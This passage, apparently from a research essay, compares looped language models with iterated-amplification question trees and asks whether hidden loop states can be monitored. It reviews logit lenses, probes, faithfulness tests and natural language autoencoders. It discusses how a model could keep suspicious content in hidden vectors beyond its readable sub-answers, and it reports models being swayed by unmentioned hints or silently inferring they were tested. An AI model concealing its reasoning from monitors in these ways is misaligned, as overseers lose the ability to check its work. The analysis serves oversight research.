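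*LoopCoder-v2* has "Only Loop Once" in its title, meaning one extra loop, or two passes in total. The paper trained four coding models with seven billion parameters each, using one to four passes. Each was trained from scratch on 18 trillion tokens and tested with the same number of passes as in training. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

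| Passes | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

Each model used the same number of passes in training and testing, so the gain from the second pass can't come from repairing an unfinished state, and the losses after that can't come from unfamiliar depth. But these models use the parallel design, in which a token's second pass starts from the previous token's state instead of its own. *LoopCoder-v2* attributes the losses mainly to this mismatch, arguing that it does about the same harm at every pass while the benefit of each pass shrinks.

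The measurements only partly support this explanation. In the four-pass model, the second pass changed the predictions most, and the next update partly reversed that change. The paper also reports that the mismatch was 30 to 45 times as large as the benefit, but this ratio means little because the mismatch is a distance between hidden vectors and the benefit is a change in predicted probabilities. The model's predictions also became sharper with each pass, even though the four-pass model did worse than the others on most benchmarks. A better test would train the same models with ordinary loops, which have no such mismatch. Until then, the recommendation applies mainly to the parallel design.

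Even the successful second pass helped less than written reasoning on some tasks. On LiveCodeBench, it added 8 points, and fine-tuning the two-pass model to write out its reasoning before answering added another 26.9.

The parallel design also offers evidence on whether loops help by adding computation or by adding sequential steps. The second pass doubles the block's computation but doesn't lengthen the path from the newest token to the next prediction. The rise from 43.0 to 64.4 suggests that extra computation can help a lot without a longer path from that token. But information from earlier tokens goes through more steps, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers could train an ordinary two-loop model on the same data and test both models on chains of known length.

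## Can a looped model be trained to match a deep question tree?

Extra loops let small models follow somewhat longer chains of facts than those in their training data. Replacing a question tree is harder, because a distilled model has to do in one forward pass what the amplified system did in hundreds of calls. Christiano and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2018 with a transformer that had no loops.

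### The 2018 experiments

The model answered questions about a list of up to 128 facts, such as the links in a network. The hand-coded algorithm that stood in for the human expert could also look up single facts. The table lists the five tasks and how often training called this algorithm.

| Task | Question | Decomposition | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k moves? | Make half the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
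| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable? | Find the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum over all matching strings? | Fill one wildcard with 0, then with 1 | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about it | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points? | Find the first step, then ask how far remains | 24,000 |

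Training began with problems of size 8 and increased the size towards 64 whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

With amplification, the model learned all five tasks in modestly more training steps than a model trained directly on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. But amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 worked examples of splitting listed in the table, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the goal as matching ordinary training with less information, not surpassing it.

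Errors can build up because each answer depends on several answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model was one level down. If each of the 243 leaves in the five-level tree had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and nothing later corrected the errors, the final answer would be wrong about 91% of the time. On tasks with exact answers, training can push the error on easy questions close to zero, but this is much less likely for judgments about cost or risk.

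The shortest-path task had no finite question tree, because the algorithm finds the first step of a path by asking the model for that first step, comparing the reply with an alternative, and keeping the better one. Training still worked because each version of the model only had to improve slightly on the model's earlier answers. The length of a tree's critical path can therefore be a poor guide to the depth a distilled model needs.

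### Permutation powering in six rounds

In permutation powering, the tree for 64 moves follows one item through 64 lookups in a row. A network that tracks all 64 items at once can instead keep doubling the number of moves it covers.

For example, if item 5 goes to place 12 in one move, and item 12 goes to place 40, then item 5 reaches place 40 in two moves. Doing this for every item gives a list of two-move destinations. Repeating the step on each new list gives the destinations after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 moves, so six rounds replace 64 successive lookups.

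Other numbers of moves below 64 also take at most six rounds, since each is a sum of some of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For example, 45 is 1 + 4 + 8 + 32. The network doubles the list in each round and moves the item whenever the sum includes the current number.

| Round | Moves covered by the list | Part of the sum for 45? | Total moves made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 1 |
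| 3 | 4 | Yes | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | Yes | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | No | 13 |
| 6 | 32 | Yes | 45 |

The 2018 model processed the facts before it received the question, so it could not interleave the two in this way. But its six fact layers and three question layers are still enough. The fact layers can compute where every item goes after 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 48 moves. Each question layer can then make one jump. For 45 moves, the jumps are 1, 12 and 32. The results don't show whether the trained model used this method.

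The experiment is good evidence that a network with a few layers can learn to replace a tree with a much longer critical path, even when its training data come from splitting questions one level at a time. However, each of these tasks has a shortcut or an easy distribution of problems. Sequential assignments come closest to an exception, because evaluating a long list of definitions is equivalent to evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which probably can't be done quickly in parallel. But each definition referred to two earlier variables picked at random, so the longest chain of dependencies was usually well below 64.

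*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tested looped models on a similar task. The models received a shuffled list of links that form a single cycle and had to predict where a walk of up to 15 steps would end. With 16 points in the cycle, a four-layer block applied eight times learned the task in all five training runs. A 32-layer model without shared weights failed in all five at the same learning rate but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. The looped model was therefore easier to train at equal depth, with about an eighth of the parameters.

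On a cycle of 16 points, no answer is more than eight steps away, because the model can also walk backwards. Sesodia and colleagues therefore tried a cycle of 32 points. One of three looped models learned walks of up to six steps. The other two, and all the unshared models, got no further than one. These models are more than deep enough for the doubling method, which would cover 15 steps in four rounds, but measurements of the hidden vectors suggest that the looped model moved along the cycle gradually instead.

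One likely reason is that these models were causal, like most language models, so each position could attend only to earlier ones. Doubling requires each fact to attend to another fact, which comes later about half the time in a shuffled list. In the 2018 model, every fact could attend to every other. Berghaus and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on spatial problems longer than those in training. Loops added 10 to 15 points of accuracy in models where all the problem's tokens could attend to each other, but only 2.5 to 10 points in causal models. The two groups of models also differed in pretraining and input format, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

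### How many loops a tree would take

The critical path is 660 layers in the independent tree and 43,620 in the dependent tree. A shared block of 30 layers would need 22 loops to match the first and 1,454 to match the second. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops, so 22 is within the range of existing models, while 1,454 is about 45 times Huginn's average.

These numbers are only a reference point. A shortcut like the one for permutation powering would need far fewer loops, but matching the depth of real calls could take many times more, because each call writes many tokens.

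A looped model that matches the tree's depth also can't do as much work in parallel. The independent tree makes 485 calls, but only 11 of them lie on the critical path. If each call processes 200 tokens, the 243 leaf calls together compute over 48,600 positions, while a looped model reading a 200-token question has only 200. Over 22 loops, it does as much computation as 11 calls, or about 1/44 of the tree's total.

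The difference in useful work may be smaller, because every call has to read its own context, and Christiano and colleagues note that understanding the context is often nearly all of the work. A single network can do this once. In their experiments, sharing that work between questions made training about ten times faster. But if 243 sub-questions each need separate computation, the looped model has to fit them into the vectors it has or receive extra blank positions. The dependent tree doesn't have this problem because only one call runs at a time, but a model without a shortcut would need the full 1,454 loops.

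### Moving written steps into the network

There is more evidence on distilling written reasoning than on distilling trees. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) starts with a teacher model that writes out its steps. A second model, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's hidden vectors from the question alone, so the system can answer without writing the steps. The system multiplied two four-digit numbers with 97% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five-digit numbers.

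A simpler method worked much better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out the steps of long multiplication. They then continued training while removing the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, so the model had to do slightly more of the work internally at each stage. By the end, it gave the answer without writing any steps.

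With this method, a 12-layer GPT-2 model multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with zero when it was trained on the answers alone. The written solution had 246 tokens, so producing it took 2,952 layers in sequence, while predicting the first token of the answer directly takes 12. Multiplication suits such a large reduction in depth because the main work is adding partial products, which a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can do.

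Deng and colleagues also tried a written solution structured as a binary tree. It multiplied by one digit at a time, then added the results in pairs until one number was left. This is a small question tree with independent branches, but it didn't make the distillation easier. Accuracy was 95% for nine digits, and the method failed for eleven.

The training was slow and sometimes unstable. At eight tokens removed per pass through the training data, the nine-digit problems need about 31 passes. Removing 16 at a time made training fail in a test with seven-digit numbers. In one comparison of two runs that differed only in their random seed, only one learned to multiply.

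School mathematics was harder to do in hidden steps. These steps helped Mistral 7B considerably, but Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored only three points higher with them than when trained on answers alone.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, a method that adds loops and blank positions to an ordinary language model. The model processes the question once. After the question come 150 blank positions in six blocks of 25, and each block stands for one step of the solution. The whole model then runs over the blank positions six times, and each loop receives the vectors from the previous one.

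During training, the vectors left after the last loop have to predict a reference solution. The 25 vectors in the third block, for example, have to predict up to 25 tokens of the third step. Training also rewards the correct final answer. In use, the model writes only the answer, which it computes from the hidden vectors. These are the accuracies on GSM8K in per cent for both methods:

| Model | No steps | Steps in hidden vectors | Written steps |
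|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Deng and colleagues | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, Deng and colleagues | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B, Deng and colleagues | 38 | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-2 (124 million), Fan and colleagues | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 1B, Fan and colleagues | 28.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3B, Fan and colleagues | 38.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

For the largest Llama model, LOTUS closed about 95% of the gap between answering directly and writing out the steps. On three other sets of math problems, it averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Most of that advantage came from one set, and on the hardest set LOTUS scored a point lower than written reasoning.

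With six loops, the largest model's score rose from 49.7% with one position per step to 67.5% with five and 70.0% with 25. This supports the concern that a looped model needs enough positions to work in parallel as well as enough depth.

The effect of depth is harder to interpret. Models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. But the model trained with six loops still scored 40.0% when it ran only two. The model trained with two loops must therefore have scored poorly partly because training went worse with fewer loops, not only because it had too little depth.

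Six steps cover 99% of the solutions in these tests, and LOTUS has to write out any further steps as text. The models also learn each solution as a single list of steps. LOTUS's success is therefore strong evidence that looped models can learn short chains, but much weaker evidence that they can learn a tree with hundreds of sub-answers.

### Training on the answer or on the steps

There are two main ways to train a looped model to replace a tree. One rewards only the final answer, without specifying the method. The other also sets a target for the hidden state after particular loops.

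Fan and colleagues compared both approaches with the 3B model. In some versions, they checked the hidden vectors after every loop instead of only after the last. They also tried training with a separate decoder that predicted the written steps from those vectors.

| Training signal in addition to the final answer | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Steps checked after the last loop | 70.0% |
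| Steps checked after every loop | 68.2% |
| Steps checked after the last loop, through a separate decoder | 68.4% |
| Steps checked after every loop, through a separate decoder | 69.9% |

Even without training on the steps, the looped model scored 25 points higher than the model that answered directly. Training on the steps added another five to seven points. Checking the steps after every loop instead of at the end lowered the score in one design and raised it in the other, by less than two points in each case. Including the steps in training therefore mattered more than when they were checked.

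A fixed target for each loop can also conflict with how the model uses its depth. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026), small models trained only on final answers had to follow eight links in a graph. One model with eight loops followed one link per loop on some examples and two on others. Another had only six loops, so it had to follow more than one link in at least some loops. Requiring exactly one link per loop would have ruled out these faster methods.

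*TraceViT* (2026) uses a less rigid approach for visual puzzles. It gives the model a fixed sequence of intermediate targets, but the model determines how many loops to spend on each. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to reward the hidden steps. An earlier method of this kind decoded Huginn's state after each loop and used another language model to grade it. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.27 percentage points but made training slower and more complicated.

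Shapiro's conversion of a small Qwen model also gave every hidden step its own training target. The skill the loops learned extended to longer problems, but how far depended on the range covered in training.

A question tree could supply many such targets. With 22 loops for the independent tree, each call on the critical path corresponds to two loops. The first ten loops cover splitting the question. The 243 leaf answers would then be due after loop 12, followed by 81 combined answers after loop 14, 27 after loop 16, nine after loop 18, three after loop 20 and the final answer after loop 22. At 25 positions per answer, the leaves alone would take up 6,075 positions, about 40 times as many as LOTUS used.

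Using the tree's sub-answers as targets could also teach the model a slower method than it needs. In permutation powering, the tree follows a single item and includes no questions about where most of the others go, but the doubling method needs the destinations of all 64. Training a model to reproduce the tree's sub-answers would therefore push it towards 64 lookups in a row, even if it had enough layers to learn the shortcut. This is a good reason to give the model some freedom, as Christiano and colleagues wanted.

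Training on final answers alone may work better if the model has more loops than the training problems require. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), accuracy on familiar problems stopped improving at about two loops, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept rising up to about 36. A developer who tested only familiar problems would have chosen far too few loops.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) suggests a middle course. In its theoretical construction, the model writes one token for every L steps of computation and does the steps in between in its loops. Training could then check the model only at those tokens. The paper warns that learning may get harder as L grows, because the written tokens give less guidance about the steps between them. Both points are conjectures that the paper does not test experimentally.

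### Compared with a model that writes its reasoning

The obvious alternative is to distil the tree into a model that writes its reasoning before it answers. In the experiments above, written reasoning was at least as accurate as hidden reasoning in almost every case. The models that wrote their reasoning learned only short solutions in a fixed format. None of these experiments compared loops with current reasoning models, which write much longer chains in which they can try several approaches and correct mistakes.

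Looped models are clearly faster. The 3B version of LOTUS took 133 milliseconds per question for hidden reasoning, compared with 339 for writing out the reasoning as short mathematical expressions. Counting the time to read the question and write the answer, LOTUS was 2.1 times as fast. Writing the steps as full sentences took 964 milliseconds, while LOTUS took 141 and was almost as accurate (68.1% compared with 68.4%).

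LOTUS was faster even though it did more computation. Six loops over 150 positions make about 900 passes through the model's layers, counting each position separately. Deng and colleagues give a median length of 24 tokens for the short solutions in the GSM8K test set, and each token takes one pass. By this rough count, LOTUS did over 35 times as much arithmetic as the model that wrote its steps. Fan and colleagues measured the delay with one question at a time, when most of a processor would otherwise be idle. A company that answers many questions at once can use that capacity for other users, so the extra arithmetic would cost it more.

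Training a looped model can also take a lot of computation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that a recurrent model can take about as much raw computation to train as an ordinary model ten times its size. Starting from a pretrained model, as LOTUS does, avoids most of this computation. A model that writes its reasoning can train on all its tokens in parallel, with no loops to backpropagate through.

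The trade-off depends heavily on the tree's shape. For the dependent tree, looping would save no sequential steps over writing tokens, and each loop would process every position instead of only the newest one. Writing is therefore better for this tree unless the model learns a shortcut in training.

Suppose that every answer in the independent tree takes 25 tokens. A model that writes out all 363 sub-answers produces 9,075 tokens, which takes 544,500 layers in sequence. A looped model with enough positions would need only 660. But a developer could also run the tree in parallel, which would shorten the critical path to 16,500 layers and still let people read every sub-answer. The case for the looped model is therefore strongest for a wide tree whose answers are needed very quickly or very often.

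### The missing experiment

None of these studies distils a real question tree into a looped language model. The 2018 experiments used trees, but their model had no loops and worked with symbols instead of ordinary language. Deng and colleagues used a binary tree, but only to multiply numbers and in a model without loops. LOTUS has loops and works with language, but it learned from single chains of a few steps.

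Such an experiment could build on iterated amplification, which adds one level of splitting at a time, by giving a recurrent-depth model more loops at each level. For the independent tree, a 30-layer block would start with two loops for questions that need no splitting and add four for each new level, reaching 22 loops at the fifth level. If accuracy stopped improving at some level, the developer could try more loops or more blank positions to find out which was lacking.

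A fair test would compare the looped model with two others trained on the same answers, one that writes out its reasoning and one with no extra depth. It would need both wide trees, whose questions can be answered in parallel, and dependent trees, whose questions rely on earlier answers. If the looped model learned the wide trees but failed on the dependent ones, the limit would probably be serial depth. If it failed mainly on the wide trees, it may not have enough positions to hold the parallel work.

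## Can the states inside a loop be read and checked?

In a question tree, each node has a written sub-question and answer, and someone checking the tree knows that the next call received only that answer. A looped model that replaced the tree would keep its sub-answers, if it formed any, in hidden vectors. Researchers can already turn a loop's state into words, but so far the words are mostly guesses at the next token, and the next loop always receives far more information than the words convey.

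### What separate calls add

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a tree structure helps. An Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3 was given 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It either wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote sub-questions and answers in one text, or answered each sub-question in a separate call that did not include the original question. For example, when the question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore, one call gave the year The Shins formed and another gave the year Paramore formed.

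Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the stated reasoning. In one test, they put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so a reader would have missed the cause of any loss of accuracy.

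| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The two improvements seem to have different causes. Most of the rise in the second row comes from writing the reasoning as questions and answers, probably because later sub-questions often quote earlier answers. But only separate calls reduced the effect of the user's suggestion, because the suggestion can't affect a call that doesn't include it. Separate calls also lowered accuracy by about four points.

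The protection was also incomplete. The call that combines the sub-answers sees the original question again, so it can still favour the answer it was inclined to give. Even with separate calls, about two thirds of the answers stayed the same despite a mistake in the reasoning, although some of the mistakes may not have mattered. When every example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer, the three methods did not clearly differ in how much this misled the model. The study covered only one model and four sets of questions. Later hint experiments with Claude and DeepSeek R1 also found hidden influences on chains of thought, but they didn't test separate calls.

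Loops lack both features that helped. They don't write out questions and answers, and a design like Huginn gives the block the whole input, including any suggestion from the user, again at every loop.

### Turning a state into words

The simplest way to read a hidden vector is the logit lens. A model normally multiplies its final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In an ordinary transformer this is only an approximation, because the model isn't trained to apply that matrix to vectors from its middle layers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) points out that looped models don't have this problem at the end of a loop, since every loop ends at the same place in the network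 as the final loop.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the hidden vector, such as which answer the model will choose. Probes can find information that the logit lens misses, but a successful probe shows only that the vector contains the information. The model may not use it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in Huginn. They asked it to calculate with three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer without writing steps. They ran 16 loops and decoded the state after each of the four layers in the block. They also used the coda lens, which sends the state through Huginn's two output layers before applying the matrix.

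The results depended heavily on the method. For one state after the fourth layer, the logit lens gave tokens such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". The fourth layer's output goes both to the coda and back to the start of the block, which might explain why its vectors look different from those of the other layers.

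This is a serious problem for a monitor. Someone who used only the logit lens on the fourth layer might have concluded that Huginn wasn't working with numbers at all. In this experiment, researchers could tell which lens was working because they knew that numbers should appear. They wouldn't know what should appear for a question about flood risk or a model's intentions.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether an intermediate result appears before the final one. A model that computes 2 × 3 + 1 step by step should favour 6 first, then 7. They applied each lens at the layer where it worked best, using the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both numbers rose quickly through the ranking in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop.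 This could mean that Huginn was using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate further.

The experiment gives little evidence of readable steps, but Huginn may have few to find because it rarely solves problems without writing out its reasoning. It answered only 19% of the arithmetic questions correctly. On GSM8K, it scored 4.9% with 32 loops when it couldn't write out its reasoning, compared with at most 38.1% when it could. Lu and colleagues also accept that the steps may exist in a form their methods can't detect.

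### When the next token stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues read the states of eight looped models after every loop, using each model's own output stage. For each generated token, they recorded the first loop after which the model's top choice never changed.

In six of the models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of tokens had settled by the end of the first loop. Huginn was slower, with 33% settled after the first loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. The top choice changed about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones.

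The later loops may still do substantial reasoning, because an average over all tokens can hide the few where the model makes a difficult decision. Many tokens in a written answer are easy to predict from grammar or the previous words. The later loops also kept changing the probabilities of other tokens after the top choice had settled, and looking only at the top token can't show what those changes meant, if anything.

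Olszowiec and colleagues also gave the models texts that stated the answer to a question, then measured attention from the last token of the prompt to that answer. In the smaller Ouro model, this attention grew 16-fold within two loops, to about twice what it would be if the model attended equally to every token. Huginn reached a similar level more slowly. Two other models never rose above equal attention, and in a third, attention shifted away from the answer. Since the measurements covered only the last layer of the block, those three models may have retrieved the answer in an earlier layer. Attention patterns might therefore help explain one looped model but be misleading for another.

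### Kinds of work, repeated in each loop

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied the layers inside the block in Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a looped model converted from Llama. In all of them except Ouro, each layer settled on a different vector, so the block repeated the same cycle of vectors in each loop. Comparing the same layer in successive loops is therefore a better way to track a model's progress than comparing different layers, whose states may differ only because the layers have different functions.

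Those jobs mostly resemble the stages of an ordinary transformer. Some layers gather information from other tokens, middle layers form the most useful general representation, and later layers prepare the prediction. The looped models go through these stages in every loop. Ouro has no separate output layers, so the first layers of its later loops have to convert the state from a prediction back into a form the layers can process. The logit lens becomes less accurate there, then recovers towards the end of the loop. An inaccurate reading in the middle of a loop therefore doesn't mean the model has lost its answer.

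Blayney and colleagues also used probes to predict the answers to multiple-choice science questions. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops, then levelled off, which is good evidence that the loops improve the state. But the probes predicted only the answer to the whole question, so they can't show whether Huginn first answered any sub-questions.

Running more loops can also make an existing interpretation unreliable. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro well beyond its usual four loops, its layers gradually changed what they did. They then trained small versions of Parcae that differed mainly in how much of the old state they carried forward. A version that carried forward a quarter kept the same stages for up to 128 loops, although training used at most 16, while a version that carried forward all of it drifted. A developer who wants to monitor a recurrent-depth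 model could therefore choose a more stable design, and should test the monitor at the largest number of loops the model will use.

### Ouro's changing answers

Zhu and colleagues go further, claiming in their abstract that Ouro's loops produce reasoning traces "more aligned with final outputs" than a chain of thought. The trace is the series of predictions that Ouro's output stage makes, one after each loop. Training rewards each prediction for being correct, so each should reflect what the state represents at that point.

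Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. The answers after loops 2 and 3 matched for 551 pairs, and the answers after loops 2 and 4 matched for only 361. Zhu and colleagues regard this disagreement as a sign of faithfulness, because an answer that was already fixed would stay the same after every loop. In comparison, a simple probe could predict the eventual answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, almost perfectly. They took this to mean that its written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

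The changes show that Ouro's later loops affect its answers. But loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, fewer than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. If loop 2 answered yes at random to 76% of the pairs and loop 4 to 24%, they would agree on about 36%. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from a general shift towards the other answer, with few changes specific to individual pairs. Comparing how often each loop answered yes would help settle this.

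A model can also have good reason to keep its first answer, since on an easy question both that answer and the reasoning that follows may be correct. The probe's success with Qwen doesn't show whether the model is reasoning correctly in this way or inventing a justification for what it has already decided.

Ouro computes its answers from its hidden states, so those states help cause the answers. This is true of the layers in any neural network, whether or not people can understand them. If Ouro predicted the first transit system after loops 1 and 2 and the second after loops 3 and 4, a reader would know when the prediction changed, but not whether the change came from a comparison of construction costs, a flood risk or just a bias toward the second option. Agreement among later predictions wouldn't explain the choice either. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a study of Ouro and Huginn which found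 that a loop's agreement with the final answer and its correctness are separate properties.

Zhu and colleagues suggest screening a draft from an early loop for safety before the user sees the answer. This requires the early and final predictions to agree, but in their faithfulness test they counted disagreement as evidence in Ouro's favour. Both the screen and the test could be useful, since most ordinary tokens settle early and only difficult decisions may change. In that case, the screen would be least reliable on the decisions where the loops matter most.

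A better test of faithfulness is to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they could not manipulate Ouro's latent reasoning, but similar experiments are possible in other models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites studies that removed, steered or transplanted hidden states, and Kohli and colleagues swapped states between questions in their small looped models.

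How to interpret such a test depends on whether the model receives the prompt again at every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state at the start of the loops. Noise four times as large as the state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text, but noise fifty times as large had little effect on Huginn and the other models that receive the prompt again at every loop. Those models already start from a random state. If a researcher altered a sub-answer in an early loop of Huginn and the final answer stayed the same, the model might not have used the sub-answer, or it might have recomputed it from the prompt.

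### Training loops to give sub-answers

Instead of searching for sub-answers, a developer could train the model to produce them. Ouro's loops already predict the next token, but that token is usually part of the final answer rather than a step towards it. LOTUS comes closer because its hidden vectors are trained to predict the written steps, which also made it more accurate.

This would give a checker a stated answer to each sub-question, as a question tree does, and the sub-question too if training included it. A person could compare each sub-answer with a source or a separate model's answer. However, even if a sub-answer is correct, the model may not have used it in its reasoning.

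In permutation powering, a model could get the answer by the doubling method but also learn to report where one item is after each single move, because training rewards those reports. Every report would be correct, but the answer would still come from the doubling method.

The next loop also receives the whole hidden state, not just the readable part. Ouro's state has 2,048 numbers for each token, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. A sub-answer of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 390 bits. A model can't use all of the state's capacity reliably, but even a small part could hold more than the sub-answer.

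Penalising the model for suspicious sub-answers could make this worse, since it might learn to keep the suspicious content in the rest of the state. A developer could ensure that the next loop used only the sub-answer by discarding the state and passing on only the text. But that would turn the loop into a written step and give up the hidden working memory that makes looping attractive.

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) warns that its own looped reasoning may be harder to inspect or monitor, and recommends external evaluation, testing and safety controls.

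### Translating states into sentences

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, translates hidden states into full sentences without needing a list of expected sub-answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic and tested it on three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models. The first receives an activation (a hidden vector from the model being studied) and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.

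If h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The usual score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include something a monitor needs to know.

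This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle learn to use a code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the first model for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

The resulting descriptions helped in audits by revealing clues that might not have appeared in a written chain of thought. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model seemed to have inferred that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. An early version also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

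Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description matched something the model used. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its state mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words, then converted the original and edited versions back into vectors. About half the time, adding the difference between the vectors to the model's state made it write a rhyme about a mouse or a house. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, although the failures show that the edit didn't always capture the whole plan.

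The descriptions often get details wrong. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. That may be enough for an auditor looking for possible problems, but may not be enough to check a sub-answer, which is often a detail such as whether an intermediate result is 7 or 8.

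*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this weakness by testing whether a monitor model could use the descriptions to tell the true account of an activation from false ones. When the false accounts described other activations, the monitor picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify a vector and still be a poor guide to whether a particular claim about it is true. The paper attributes this to training, which rewards details that distinguish one vector from another whether or not they are accurate.

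More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more accurate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of verifiably false claims in the Anthropic study did not fall as training continued. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the system to model the range of vectors that fit a description instead of one best guess. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

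In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on problems that matter for monitoring, including whether a hint had misled a model and whether the model had silently made something up. They improved the results by combining vectors from several layers and positions, and also reduced the number of false claims. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse.

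Applying this method to loops would raise further problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read one middle-to-late layer, but a looped model's intermediate results might appear in different layers and loops. Huginn's layers differ sharply, which suggests that a translator trained on one layer could fail on the next. There would also be 32,000 states to describe if a model ran 32 loops for each token of a 1,000-token answer, even if the monitor read only one layer per loop. At 100 words each, the descriptions would total 3.2 million words, so another model would have to read most of them.

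The rhyme experiment suggests a way to check a translator on loops. For 2 × 3 + 1, researchers could change the description of an intermediate state from 6 to 8, convert the edited description back into a vector, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 9. If it reliably did, they would have good evidence that the model uses the intermediate result they had read. They still wouldn't know whether the model also uses other information, which separate calls in a question tree are meant to prevent.

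## Does a cap on loops bound the hidden reasoning in a whole answer?

Hidden reasoning can continue after the model writes a token, because later tokens can read hidden vectors from earlier ones through the KV cache. In most designs, a cap on loops per token still limits the hidden depth of the whole answer. But if an early loop can read what a later loop stored for the previous token, the hidden computation can get longer with every token, even if every token stays within the cap.

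### How the path gets longer

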